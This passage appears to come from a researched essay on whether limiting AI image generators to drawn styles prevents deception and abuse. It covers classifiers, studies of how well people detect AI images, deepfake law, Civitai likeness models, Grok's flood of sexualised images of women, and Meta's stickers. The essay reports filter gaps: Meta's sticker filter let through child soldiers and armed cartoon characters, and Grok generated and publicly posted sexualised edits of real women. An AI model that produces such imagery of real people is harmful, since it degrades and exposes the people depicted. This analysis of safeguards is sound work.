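These studies dealt with artistic styles, and photorealism would probably be harder to remove. Van Gogh's paintings are a small part of what a general model has learned, but it probably learned what most things look like from photographs. If thoroughly removing one object can damage unrelated ones, thoroughly removing photorealism might damage nearly everything. A developer who wants a drawing-only model has good reason to train it to use a new default style, as Meta did, before trying to remove the old one.

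### Checking the finished picture

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a classifier reject any picture that looks like a photograph. This check does not depend on the wording of the prompt, so it can catch failures that the other methods miss. It can also wrongly reject drawings or accept photorealistic pictures.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives figures for a related classifier, which OpenAI used to detect photorealistic people, especially children, in pictures that users uploaded for editing. In a test on almost 4,000 images, of which about half showed photorealistic people, it flagged 99% of the images that did. About 90% of the images it flagged showed such a person. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly one in nine of the other images.

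At that error rate, a classifier in a cartoon app would reject many harmless pictures. Suppose an app makes 10,000 pictures a day and ten come out photorealistic. The classifier would catch nearly all ten, but it would also reject about 1,100 harmless cartoons. The developer could make it less strict, but it would then miss more photorealistic pictures. A classifier in a real app might do better, since the app's drawings could be easier to tell from photographs than OpenAI's test images were. But it would also have to recognise photorealistic dogs and explosions, which OpenAI's classifier did not cover.

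Image generators commonly use output checks to filter content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a system that checks both the request and the finished image. OpenAI tested it on prompts written to produce forbidden images, and with the main model, 1.09% of these prompts still produced a forbidden image that a user would have seen. The test covered subjects such as violence and sex, so it does not directly estimate how often style checks would fail, but it shows that several layers of checking can still miss some images.

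A style classifier is most useful when the model it checks already produces mostly drawings. If the model made one photorealistic picture in 1,000, and the classifier missed one in 100 of those, about one picture in 100,000 would be photorealistic and reach users. This assumes that the two failures are independent, which they may not be, because a picture halfway between a painting and a photograph could get past both the model and the classifier.

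### What Apple has disclosed

Apple confirmed that it used adapters in a June 2024 talk for developers, the *Platforms State of the Union*. After describing how it fine-tuned, compressed and sped up its on-device language model, the company said it had applied a similar process to a diffusion model, "using adapters for different styles and Genmoji". The original Image Playground therefore combined a closed menu of styles with weights trained for those styles.

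This suggests that by "underlying model" Craig Federighi meant the model before Apple adapted it to the three styles. It doesn't show whether Apple ever tried to remove that model's ability to make photorealistic images.

Apple has said much less about the image model than about its language models. In its June 2024 overview, Apple mentioned the diffusion model and promised more information soon, but gave training methods and test results only for language models. A year later, Apple (2025) described a collection of more than 10 billion images with text, which it used to train its models to understand images rather than generate them. Apple's January 2026 data summary covers all its generative models together and mentions synthetic images and captions, but doesn't specify which models they were used to train.

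Neither the 2024 overview nor the 2026 summary gives the size of the original image model, the number of photographs in its training data or the source of the pictures used to train it in each style. Apple said in 2024 that it scans inputs and outputs, but not whether the scans check for photorealism as well as forbidden subjects. It also did not publish how often the finished app produced pictures that could pass for photographs.

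## Whether drawn images prevent deception

A generator that never strays from its drawn styles could protect people from deception in three ways, which defenders of the restriction tend to run together:

- Viewers can tell that a picture is not a photograph.
- Viewers can tell that AI made it.
- The picture does not mislead viewers about the world.

People can recognise a painting as a painting without knowing that AI made it. In a 2024 online test, 84% of people thought a human had made an AI-generated picture of Paris, though presumably few of them took it for a photograph.

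Photorealistic images do not always mislead people. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes AI images on TikTok and Instagram that mock political leaders. Most of the images are photorealistic but show situations too implausible to pass for real.

A picture can also mislead people who know it is a drawing. If a cartoon of a ballot box had the wrong election date underneath, everyone could see that it was a drawing, and some people might guess that AI drew it, but they might still turn up to vote a day late.

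Restricting an image generator to drawn styles directly controls only whether its pictures look like photographs. The other two benefits may or may not follow from that.

### Telling AI photographs from real ones

A ban on photorealism prevents deception only if people would otherwise mistake AI images for photographs, and they often do. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 guesses from Microsoft's online game "Real or Not", in which players saw 15 pictures and guessed whether each was real or AI-generated. Some 12,500 players made these guesses in one week of August 2024. They were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

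The game was not especially hard. Roca and colleagues included AI images with visible faults as well as convincing ones, to get a realistic sample of what people come across. Players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes and city views. The pictures came from older generators, such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6, and the team expected people to do worse with pictures from newer generators.

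In other experiments, average accuracy ranged from 54% to 85%, probably in large part because the experiments used different pictures. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult ones, and his 165 users were right only 54% of the time. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports that 1,664 people were right 85% of the time when they judged real portraits and ones from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. That experiment ran from August 2025 to January 2026, so people do not always do worse as generators improve.

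*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with more than 50,000 participants. For the main part of the experiment, the researchers made over 3,000 AI images of people and kept the 450 that looked most realistic. Participants correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real photographs, even after the researchers had left out the pictures that almost everyone got right. Close-up portraits were harder to judge than full-length pictures, perhaps because a face against a blurred background leaves less room for visible mistakes.

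How well people detect fake pictures can depend more on the generator than on the subject. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and cracked screens. They had six generators imitate each photograph, then showed a mixture of real and fake pictures to 136 people without forensic training. The participants were right 64.8% of the time overall. They caught 93% of the fakes from the easiest generator to detect but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, about as many as they would have caught by guessing. Four AI models that judged the same pictures caught only about 6% of the Gemini fakes on average.

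In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators released between 2020 and 2025, and found that faces from the newer generators were not necessarily harder to spot. Teaching people about typical faults, such as misshapen teeth or hair that merges with skin, improved their accuracy in most conditions, and it had not fallen significantly five months later. Training might therefore prevent some of the deception that a ban on photorealism is meant to prevent, but only for people who take it, and only while generators keep making those faults.

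Participants in these experiments knew that some of the pictures were fake, and their only task was to find them. People scrolling through their phones usually haven't been told to expect fakes and aren't looking for them. But people outside a laboratory often know who sent a picture and whether the event is plausible, and the experiments mostly removed that context, so it is hard to say whether people detect fakes better or worse in everyday life.

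People also mistake real photographs for fakes. Tan and colleagues' participants wrongly rejected 36% of the real pictures, including about half of the real receipts. In the Microsoft game, the three most misleading pictures out of more than 1,000 were all real. Only 12.6% of players judged the most misleading one to be real. It was a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan with odd light and a helicopter whose blades seemed frozen. Kamali and colleagues mention a politician who falsely claimed that a genuine photograph of an opponent was AI-generated. Convincing fakes make such claims more believable. A company that withholds photorealism avoids adding to this problem, but it cannot restore trust in photographs while other generators keep producing fakes.

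None of these experiments tested cartoons. Tan and colleagues worded their instructions to keep cartoons and posters out of the fakes because such pictures would not resemble evidence. The results show how much trouble viewers have with photorealistic images, which a style restriction prevents a generator from producing when it works. They do not show how often viewers would mistake one of Apple's drawings for a photograph, though presumably they would almost never mistake a plainly drawn one.

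### Telling AI drawings from human ones

 Experiments with drawings and paintings give little support to Willison's premise that an obvious drawn style marks an image as AI-made.

Ha, Passananti and colleagues (*Organic or Diffused*, 2024) collected 280 works by human artists in seven styles, including cartoon and sketch, and had five generators make 350 images in the same styles. They asked people to sort a random selection into human and AI work. The 177 ordinary users were right 59% of the time. They mistook about 41% of the human works for AI images and about the same share of the AI images for human work.

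A drawn style did not seem to help people recognize AI images. They judged about 64% of the cartoons and 63% of the photographs correctly, but only 55% of the sketches, which are the nearest match for Apple's third style.

Training in art helped people tell AI images from human work. More than 3,800 professional artists who volunteered for the study scored 75% overall, 82% on cartoons and 70% on sketches. A panel of 13 artists with experience of spotting AI images reached 83%. They looked for details most people would miss, such as sketch lines that seemed to come from both pencil and charcoal. But they mistook about a fifth of the human works for AI, often because the artist had made a careless error.

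In 2024, the writer Scott Alexander ran a larger test for readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. About 11,000 people judged whether 50 pictures, ranging from Renaissance paintings to digital art, were made by humans or AI. The median participant got 60% right, according to his post *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*. Alexander had warned them not to judge by style, because each style included both human and AI work, but they did anyway. He calculated that if each style had been split evenly between the two, readers would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century pictures human, but only 31% of the digital ones.

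Viewers do, then, take some styles as a sign of AI, as Willison hoped, but the sign is unreliable. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers picture by picture. These are some of the results:

| Picture | Who made it | Share of people who thought a human made it |
|---|---|---|
| Giant Ship | Human | 16% |
| Fancy Car | Human | 23% |
| Blue Hair Anime Girl | Human | 51% |
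| Anime Girl in Black | AI | 20% |
| Green Hills | AI | 74% |
| Paris Scene | AI | 84% |

Most people correctly identified the AI-generated anime girl, but they were evenly split over the one drawn by a human, and a large majority thought AI had made the digital paintings of the ship and the car. A rule such as "if it looks digital, AI made it" catches many AI pictures but also mislabels the work of human artists who use the same style.

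Chen and colleagues also found that people were about 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. This was equally true of AI and human pictures. People may enjoy a picture more when they believe a human made it, or they may infer a human artist from their enjoyment, and the data don't show which. Either way, the AI cartoons that people like best may be the ones they are least likely to recognise as AI.

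A narrower version of Willison's claim, that people can learn to recognise a particular product's pictures, is more plausible. Alexander left out most pictures in the usual style of OpenAI's DALL-E because he thought everyone already knew that style was AI. Roca and colleagues similarly suspected that players had learned to recognise the polished look of popular generators. Apple's app had only three styles, so people who saw many of its pictures might learn to recognise them too. But they would be relying on familiarity with the app's styles rather than on the pictures being drawn.

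Mistakes about who drew a picture can also cause harm. Ha and colleagues point to people who sold AI images as human art or entered them in competitions that did not allow them. Limiting a generator to drawn styles does not prevent this fraud, because it can still produce drawings that people pass off as human art. But whether a person or a program drew a cartoon matters little to someone who only wants to know whether an event took place.

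### Persuasion without a fake photograph

A drawing of a minister taking a bribe can persuade people that he is corrupt, even though it isn't evidence that he took one. Viewers who already suspect him, or who trust the friend who posted the drawing, may read it as a claim that he is corrupt and become more convinced. False written accusations can be widely believed in the same way, without any photograph.

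Other pictures contain no claim that could be true or false. When a cartoonist draws a politician as a rat, the drawing associates the politician with disgust. The cartoonist does not expect anyone to take it literally, and the association may be just as strong for viewers who know it is a cartoon.

*The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) gives a harsher example from /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. It describes an AI-generated imitation of a Disney-Pixar film poster, titled "4,000,000 Babies", which shows an elderly man in Jewish religious dress holding two babies in a desert. The paper interprets it as mockery of Jewish families that draws on an antisemitic stereotype. Viewers can take in the insult without believing that the film exists, and they need to recognise the imitation to get the joke.

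Political campaigners have their own reasons to avoid fake photographs. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 national elections. The interviewees included fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and in India also political consultants, influencers and advertisers who made political content with AI. Many had expected a wave of deepfakes but saw relatively few. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, and often made their use of AI obvious to protect their reputations and avoid legal trouble.

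Creators sometimes made their use of AI obvious with a label or a visible watermark. More often, according to Daepp and colleagues, it was obvious because the picture looked cartoonish or exaggeratedly realistic. Many of the pictures were also meant to praise a candidate rather than attack one. A generator that makes only cartoons would hardly hinder campaigners like these, and they might even want the cartoon look.

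The interviews may understate deception, since people who make secret fakes have good reason not to discuss them with researchers. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites a Microsoft analysis of influence operations by groups that supposedly supported the Chinese Communist Party. The groups used AI to make both propaganda drawings and photorealistic images intended to deceive. A restriction to drawn styles would have interfered only with the photorealistic images.

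The number of pictures may matter as much as their style. People whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed in Taiwan worried less about any single fake than about attempts to make certain opinions seem more common online than they were. AI makes this easier by producing many variations on a message, in several languages, at little cost. A person who sees the same complaint in 20 different cartoons may wrongly conclude that many people share it, even though none of the cartoons is a false record of an event.

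These accounts describe what people made and why, but they do not show that the pictures changed anyone's mind. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* calls research on the persuasiveness of AI images "very limited". A good test would show three groups the same false claim, one with a photorealistic image, one with a cartoon and one with no picture, and compare how many people in each group believed it. The photorealistic image would very likely have an advantage for a claim about a specific event, such as an explosion. The advantage could easily be small for ridicule, or for a general claim that a politician is greedy.

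### The European definition of a deep fake

European law also distinguishes pictures that could pass for real from those that could not. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a "deep fake" as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

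A cartoon of a real prime minister surfing with an alligator meets the condition about resemblance, because viewers can recognise the prime minister, but fails the condition about authenticity, because nobody would take it for a genuine record. Most drawn images, including cruel ones, fail the authenticity condition too, so the Act's duty to disclose deep fakes does not cover them. Its separate duty to mark AI output so that software can detect it applies regardless of style.

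The words "or truthful" may leave room for exceptions. Courtroom artists draw trials where cameras are not allowed, and newspapers print their sketches as reports of what happened. An AI-generated sketch of a real celebrity in the dock, presented as a courtroom artist's work, could falsely appear truthful, which would arguably make it a deep fake under the Act. Such cases are unusual because they depend on a setting where people already rely on drawings as records.

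Daepp and colleagues found that some journalists and researchers use "deepfake" more loosely than the European definition does, applying it to any use of AI to represent a person, or even to everything that generative AI makes. By either standard, Image Playground has made deepfakes since its release, because users could make cartoons of their friends. When John Giannandrea said that Apple did not want to make deepfakes easy, he must have meant something closer to the European definition.

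### False photographic evidence

A style restriction also does the most good for pictures that people would accept as a record. Tan and colleagues cite reports of online shoppers who allegedly used AI to make goods look rotten or damaged in photographs, then asked for refunds. The platforms said they could not tell whether AI had made the pictures. In early 2025, someone who asked Apple's own model for a cracked phone screen would have got a cartoon of one, which no seller would accept as proof of damage.

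Larger deceptions can depend on photorealism in the same way. Daepp and colleagues recall that in 2023, an AI image that seemed to show the Pentagon after a bombing set off a brief stock market sell-off. Investors reacted because they thought the image was a photograph of an attack. A drawing of the same scene would have given them no reason to sell, unless a source they trusted had vouched for it.

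A style restriction that works stops one product from producing this kind of false evidence. Its advantage over a content filter is that it does not have to recognise in advance which requests are dangerous. A filter that looked for violence or famous names would allow a cracked screen, because the subject is harmless. The dishonest shopper can still use another generator to make the fake photograph, or to turn Apple's cartoon into one.

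## Drawn images of real people

A likeness is any depiction that lets a viewer recognise a particular person, whether or not it is realistic. A newspaper cartoon of a president is a likeness, but a photorealistic portrait of a woman who does not exist is not. A deepfake of a real person is a realistic likeness. Restricting a generator to drawn styles removes the realism, but viewers can still recognise the person.

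Recognition depends partly on who is looking. Pupils may recognise a classmate in a drawing from her braces and the friend standing next to her, though a stranger would see only a girl in a school jumper. A name in the caption can identify someone even when the drawing is a poor likeness. An ordinary person is most likely to be recognised by her friends, family and colleagues, whose opinions matter most to her.

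Apple designed Image Playground to make likenesses of people. Users choose someone from the People album in their photo library and then a photograph of that person. According to MacRumors, the app follows the angle, lighting and look of that photograph, so users can try several and keep the closest likeness. Typing "Taylor Swift" does not work, because the app can only match names to people in the album. But the app also accepts imported photographs, and the MacRumors guide recommends importing one to make a picture of Tim Cook, who ran Apple when the app came out. The limit on names therefore does little to stop someone who has a photograph, and a school bully usually has photographs of his classmates. Neither method requires the consent of the person in the picture.

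### How well people recognise drawn faces

Caricaturists exaggerate whatever makes a face unusual. Psychologists can do the same with software, by comparing a person's face with an average of many faces and enlarging the differences:

c = a + k(f − a)

Here a is a measurement of the average face, such as nose length, f is the same measurement of the person's face, and c is that measurement in the finished picture. The number k sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose the average nose is 50 mm long and a man's is 54 mm. With k = 1, the picture is accurate. With k = 1.5, it is a caricature with a 56 mm nose. With k = 0.5, it is an "anti-caricature" with a 52 mm nose, which is closer to the average.

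An exaggerated drawing of a face can be easier to recognise than an accurate one. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* reviews experiments in which caricaturing improved recognition of both line drawings and photographs, while moving faces closer to the average made recognition slower and less accurate. *The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces* describes the earlier work as showing a benefit only for line drawings. Under both accounts, a drawing can be obviously unrealistic without being harder to recognise.

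Very simple drawings partly hide who a person is. *The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces* notes that recognising the sparse line drawings in earlier experiments took around four seconds, even with caricaturing. Apple's Animation style probably gives viewers more to go on, because it has colour, shading and hair, which those drawings lacked. However, a house style that gives everyone large eyes and a small nose acts as an anti-caricature by moving each face towards a common one. Some of Apple's drawings may have been poor likenesses for this reason, or because the app got a person's skin or hair wrong. Any protection this gave would be accidental, and would be weakest for people with a distinctive feature that survives the style, such as a large beard.

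According to the fMRI paper, people who learn a new face from a caricature are better at recognising the undistorted face later. A cruel drawing of a woman could therefore help strangers recognise her in the street, although the experiments were done in a laboratory and did not study harassment.

### The right of publicity

American law often protects a person's likeness even when the image isn't realistic. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Spivak (2019) lists this right, along with defamation and privacy claims, among the remedies that deepfake victims might pursue. Two California Supreme Court decisions show how the right of publicity applies to drawings.

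*Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001) concerned an artist who sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act. Nobody would have mistaken the drawing for a photograph, but it was an accurate portrait, and the company that owned the rights to the Stooges won. The court asked whether the celebrity's likeness was one of the raw materials of an original work or its "very sum and substance". It accepted that Saderup was skilled, but found that he had added nothing significant to a conventional portrait and was mainly selling the Stooges' fame.

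*Winter v. DC Comics* (2003) had the opposite outcome. The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter sued over a comic with two villains called Johnny and Edgar Autumn, who had the brothers' pale faces and long white hair but were half human and half worm. Readers could tell who the villains were based on, but the court ruled for the publisher because the artists had turned the brothers into fanciful characters with a part in a larger story.

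The court decided both cases by looking at how much the artist had added to the likeness. The medium did not decide either case, since both works were drawings of recognisable people. If someone used Image Playground to draw a film star in the Animation style and sold the result on mugs, the cartoon look would be a weak defence, because the app applies it to every face. A picture of the same star as a worm in a Western would be easier to defend. But most users of the app send their pictures to friends and sell nothing, so they face little risk under this right. The right also offers little help to a pupil whose classmates pass round a cruel cartoon of her, since they are not using it commercially.

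### Laws on sexual deepfakes

Recent laws on sexual deepfakes apply even if no one makes money from them, but several require realism. The main American one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, made it a federal crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, as Government Technology's *4 in 5 People Want Protection Against AI Deepfakes* reports. The Act calls such an image a "digital forgery", which must show an identifiable person and, to a reasonable viewer, be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". A sexual cartoon of a real woman can show her identifiably, but it isn't realistic enough to meet this definition.

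British law has a similar requirement for pictures of adults. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, noted that critics had faulted the Online Safety Act for banning the sharing of sexual deepfakes but not their creation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent. The offence applies only if the image "appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person". A wholly drawn picture falls outside this wording, however recognisable the person is. The word "include" might cover a photograph of someone's real face on a drawn body, but a court would have to decide.

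In Britain, AI-generated sexual abuse images of children are illegal even if they look like cartoons. *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child sexual abuse images and has them taken down, explains that the law treats AI images that look like photographs in the same way as real photographs. Cartoon-style images fall into a separate category of prohibited content.

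Lawmakers have a reason to limit laws on sexual images of adults to realistic ones. A law against every sexual drawing of a recognisable person could cover satirical cartoons of politicians, and it is fairly easy to judge whether a picture looks like a photograph. But this limit makes the most sense if the main harm of these pictures is that viewers might believe them. A generator that reliably produces only drawings makes almost nothing that meets the definition in either of the two laws on adults, which benefits the company that runs it. Whether the people depicted benefit as much depends on why such pictures hurt them.

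### Harm without belief

Some evidence comes from public attitudes to fakes that nobody is expected to believe. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos. Participants considered pornographic deepfakes made without consent extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for their makers. Labelling these videos as fictional did not make participants think them less wrongful, although the label made a substantial difference for other deepfakes. Participants also thought a non-pornographic deepfake much less wrongful if it did not show something damaging in itself, such as illegal drug use.

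Viewers can tell from an obviously drawn style, much as they could from a label, that the scene never happened. If the style has no other effect, it should make a picture of a colleague taking drugs much less objectionable, but a sexual picture of her only slightly less so. A style restriction would then help least with sexual pictures, which people consider worse.

However, a labelled deepfake still shows what looks like the woman's own naked body, while a cartoon shows a body that someone has plainly made up, so people may find the cartoon less of a violation. Kugler and Pace's main study concerned videos and labels, so it doesn't show how much difference this makes. It is still evidence against the simpler argument that a sexual picture is harmless as long as nobody believes it is real.

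In a follow-up study, people judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing someone's real intimate pictures without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Kugler and Pace concluded that American courts should treat bans on the two alike. They did not want courts to rely on defamation law for pornographic deepfakes, because it protects victims less. Real intimate pictures are not false, so if deepfakes do the same kind of harm, that harm cannot come only from their being false.

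*Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) separates the harm of distributing a sexual deepfake from the harm of making one. On this account, making one infringes the depicted person's sexual privacy even if the maker never shows it to anyone, because it exploits their sexual identity for someone else's gratification. Mahr, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argues that sexualised deepfakes are "technologies of power" and not just deceptive media. Neither argument is clearly limited to photorealistic images. A man who has an app draw his colleague naked also uses her without her consent, though a more realistic picture may well exploit her more.

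The damage a fake does to someone's reputation can also last after people stop believing it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that people often keep their first emotional response to a fake after learning that it isn't real, so exposing it may not restore the victim's standing in the community. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) found that women were more likely to face blame and moral judgement, even over content that people knew to be fake. Many of the women saw legal action as impossible or risky and preferred to keep quiet. In a law journal note, George (2024) argues that knowing a deepfake is fake does little to undo the harm to reputation, and so does little to defeat a defamation claim.

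PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a similar result from an experiment with political deepfakes. Fact-checks made participants less likely to believe that the videos were real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the negative feeling had faded by the end of the week. The effect may last longer for a girl whose classmates see her every day and can bring the picture up again than for a politician whom viewers see once in an experiment.

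All of this evidence concerns fakes that look real. A person who learns that a convincing video is fake has still seen it, and may have believed it at first. A cartoon doesn't create that initial belief, so drawings are likely to do less of this damage, but the studies give no reason to expect them to do none.

Kugler and Pace also measured the views of the public, who may be more forgiving than the people in the pictures. The two groups might disagree about the sort of picture users request from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that 72% of the requests it studied concerned images of women, and that 98% of those were sexualised. Requests about men were less often explicitly sexual (66%), but users wanted to demean them, for example by making them "gross" or dressing them as a "terrorist". Labelling such a picture as fictional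 would probably satisfy most onlookers, but the man in it might feel no better, and a cartoon version could humiliate him almost as much.

### Deepfake models that anyone can download

The other tools Giannandrea mentioned in defending Apple's limit are plentiful. Hawkins and colleagues counted deepfake models on Civitai, a website where people share image models, up to December 2024. They found 34,439 tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. About 80% were small adapters of the kind that can also hold a generator to one style. These teach an open model to draw one person's face and body.

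Not all of the subjects were famous. Over 1,000 of the models had tags that linked the person to Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted individual women and one depicted a man. The team also hand-labelled a separate set of models from Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site. About 2,000 of these were deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women.

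Many uploaders reported making a new model from as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. A hobbyist with a good gaming computer could do this, though not someone who has only a phone. A small group of about 2,800 people had contributed all the "Celebrity" models, and one of them had made 975.

These figures suggest that Apple's limit does nothing to stop a determined person. They are weaker evidence about casual misuse, because downloads don't show what pictures people made, and Hawkins and colleagues made no images with the models, for ethical reasons. Many downloaders may have made no sexual pictures, since only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy". But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags.

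Hawkins and colleagues also noticed that the "Celebrity" models were almost all made to produce photorealistic pictures. Open models can draw in any style, so people who wanted pictures of a particular woman seem to have strongly preferred realism. The argument about ease of misuse depends on drawings being less useful for abuse. This finding supports that claim, but imperfectly, because people who make cartoon models may use other tags.

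The supply of tools can also shrink. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a 404 Media report that Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025, after Hawkins and colleagues had collected their data. With each such ban, it matters more whether the apps that come with a phone or a social network can make images of real people.

### Grok and the effect of making misuse easy

The clearest evidence that ease of use matters comes from Grok, the chatbot built into X. In late December 2025, Musk announced that users could edit any image on X with one click. Many users asked Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly.

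*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* report, found that Grok's output rose to more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, from 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran AI classifiers on 525,000 of the images and checked some of the results by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

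The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a different method and reached a higher figure in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The group took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had made in 11 days. It used an AI tool to identify photorealistic, sexualised pictures of people, and staff reviewed the pictures of apparent children by hand.

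| | In the sample of 20,000 | Share of sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of adults and children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Of these, likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The total for children rests on only 101 pictures, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The group's share of sexualised images was larger than the newspaper's partly because the group included men and children, and its definition of a sexualised image covered people in swimwear. A third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), fell between the two. It found people in minimal clothing in 53% of about 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

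None of these figures is a count of victims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not have the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many of the people had consented, were already in swimwear, or did not exist. Even so, the scale far exceeded that of older sources. At its peak in 2023, Mr. Deepfakes, a large forum for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because a video takes more work than a picture and those videos were probably more explicit than many of Grok's images.

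Tools for undressing people in photographs existed before December 2025, and so did the models on Civitai. Yet a great many people used the new button on X within days, which suggests that not everyone who wanted such pictures was already making them elsewhere. Convenience may not be the only reason for the rise, since Musk also publicised the feature by posting a picture of himself in a bikini, and users could see one another's results and join in. But an app that comes with every new phone has some of the same advantages.

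Use also fell when X made it harder. On 8 or 9 January X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images dropped sharply. The following week it blocked requests for real people in revealing clothes. By 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Some users may have moved to Grok's own website and app, where they could still make more explicit pictures, but those pictures no longer appeared publicly under a woman's own posts.

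Two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the images in November 2026. The title of Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) indicates that they allege the company designed part of the product to produce nudity, which goes further than alleging that it failed to stop misuse. Such a design would be close to the opposite of what Apple did in 2024.

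The Grok case strongly supports making abuse harder, but it gives weaker support for doing so by restricting style. X reduced the flood of abusive images with a paywall and a limit on content, while Grok went on making photorealistic pictures of other things. If X had limited Grok to cartoons instead, it would have stopped the photorealistic pictures and any that viewers could have believed were real. Users could still have asked for a recognisable woman in a bikini, drawn in the style of an animated film, and Grok could still have posted it under her photograph, though fewer people would probably have bothered.

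The reduction is hard to estimate because the main counts left out cartoons or did not separate them from other images. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate also estimated about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, mostly Japanese anime. If the group scaled up this number as it did the others, the estimate is based on only about 43 pictures. Some or all of the images may have shown fictional characters, and the report gives no matching figure for adults.

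Later reporting shows that some people make sexualised pictures of real women in a drawn style even when a photorealistic one is available. In June 2026, *WIRED* found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women, including a member of Congress, that Grok users had continued to make. *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the investigation, reports that some of this material looked photorealistic and some was stylised.

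## Violent, hateful and sexual images in cartoon form

Restricting an image generator to drawn styles does not limit what its pictures show. A drawn massacre, swastika or sexual image of a child can cause trouble without looking like a photograph. Meta and Google each learned this within days of people trying their image generators.

### Armed characters in Meta's stickers

Meta launched its AI stickers on 27 September 2023, according to Business Insider, initially for only some of its English-speaking users. Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023) promised visible markers on pictures from its other image tools but not on stickers, because they "are not photorealistic" and so were unlikely to mislead anyone. For harmful subjects, Meta relied instead on filters, including algorithms that scanned results before users saw them.

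About a week later Pier-Olivier Desbiens, an artist in Montreal, posted stickers he had made. Vice's *Meta’s Deranged AI-Generated Stickers Include Waluigi with a Gun, Child Soldiers* lists child soldiers, a Nintendo character with a rifle and a nude Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. VentureBeat reported that other users got Mickey Mouse smoking marijuana and Winnie the Pooh holding a rifle.

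All of these were cartoons, so the style restriction had worked. The filter had partly worked too. The Verge's *Facebook’s new AI-generated stickers are lewd, rude, and occasionally nude* (2023) reported that some words triggered a warning about Meta's rules. But "World Trade Center" alone sometimes produced a problematic sticker, so a user could get an offensive picture without asking for one. Training may have added to the problem. Sinha and colleagues had trained their sticker model to match prompts closely, and a model that is better at drawing an angry hippo on request is probably also better at drawing a child with a gun.

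Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, referred VentureBeat to the launch page, with its warning that the models "could return inaccurate or inappropriate outputs", and said the company would keep improving the features. In its paper on Emu, the model behind the stickers, Meta acknowledged that Emu could still produce offensive images after hours of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad results, according to The Decoder's *The Internet is already having "fun" with Meta's generative AI stickers*. The company also described its gradual release as a precaution. This limited how many people could make the stickers but not how many saw them, since Desbiens' post drew more than two million views.

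### Cartoon Nazis in Pixel Studio

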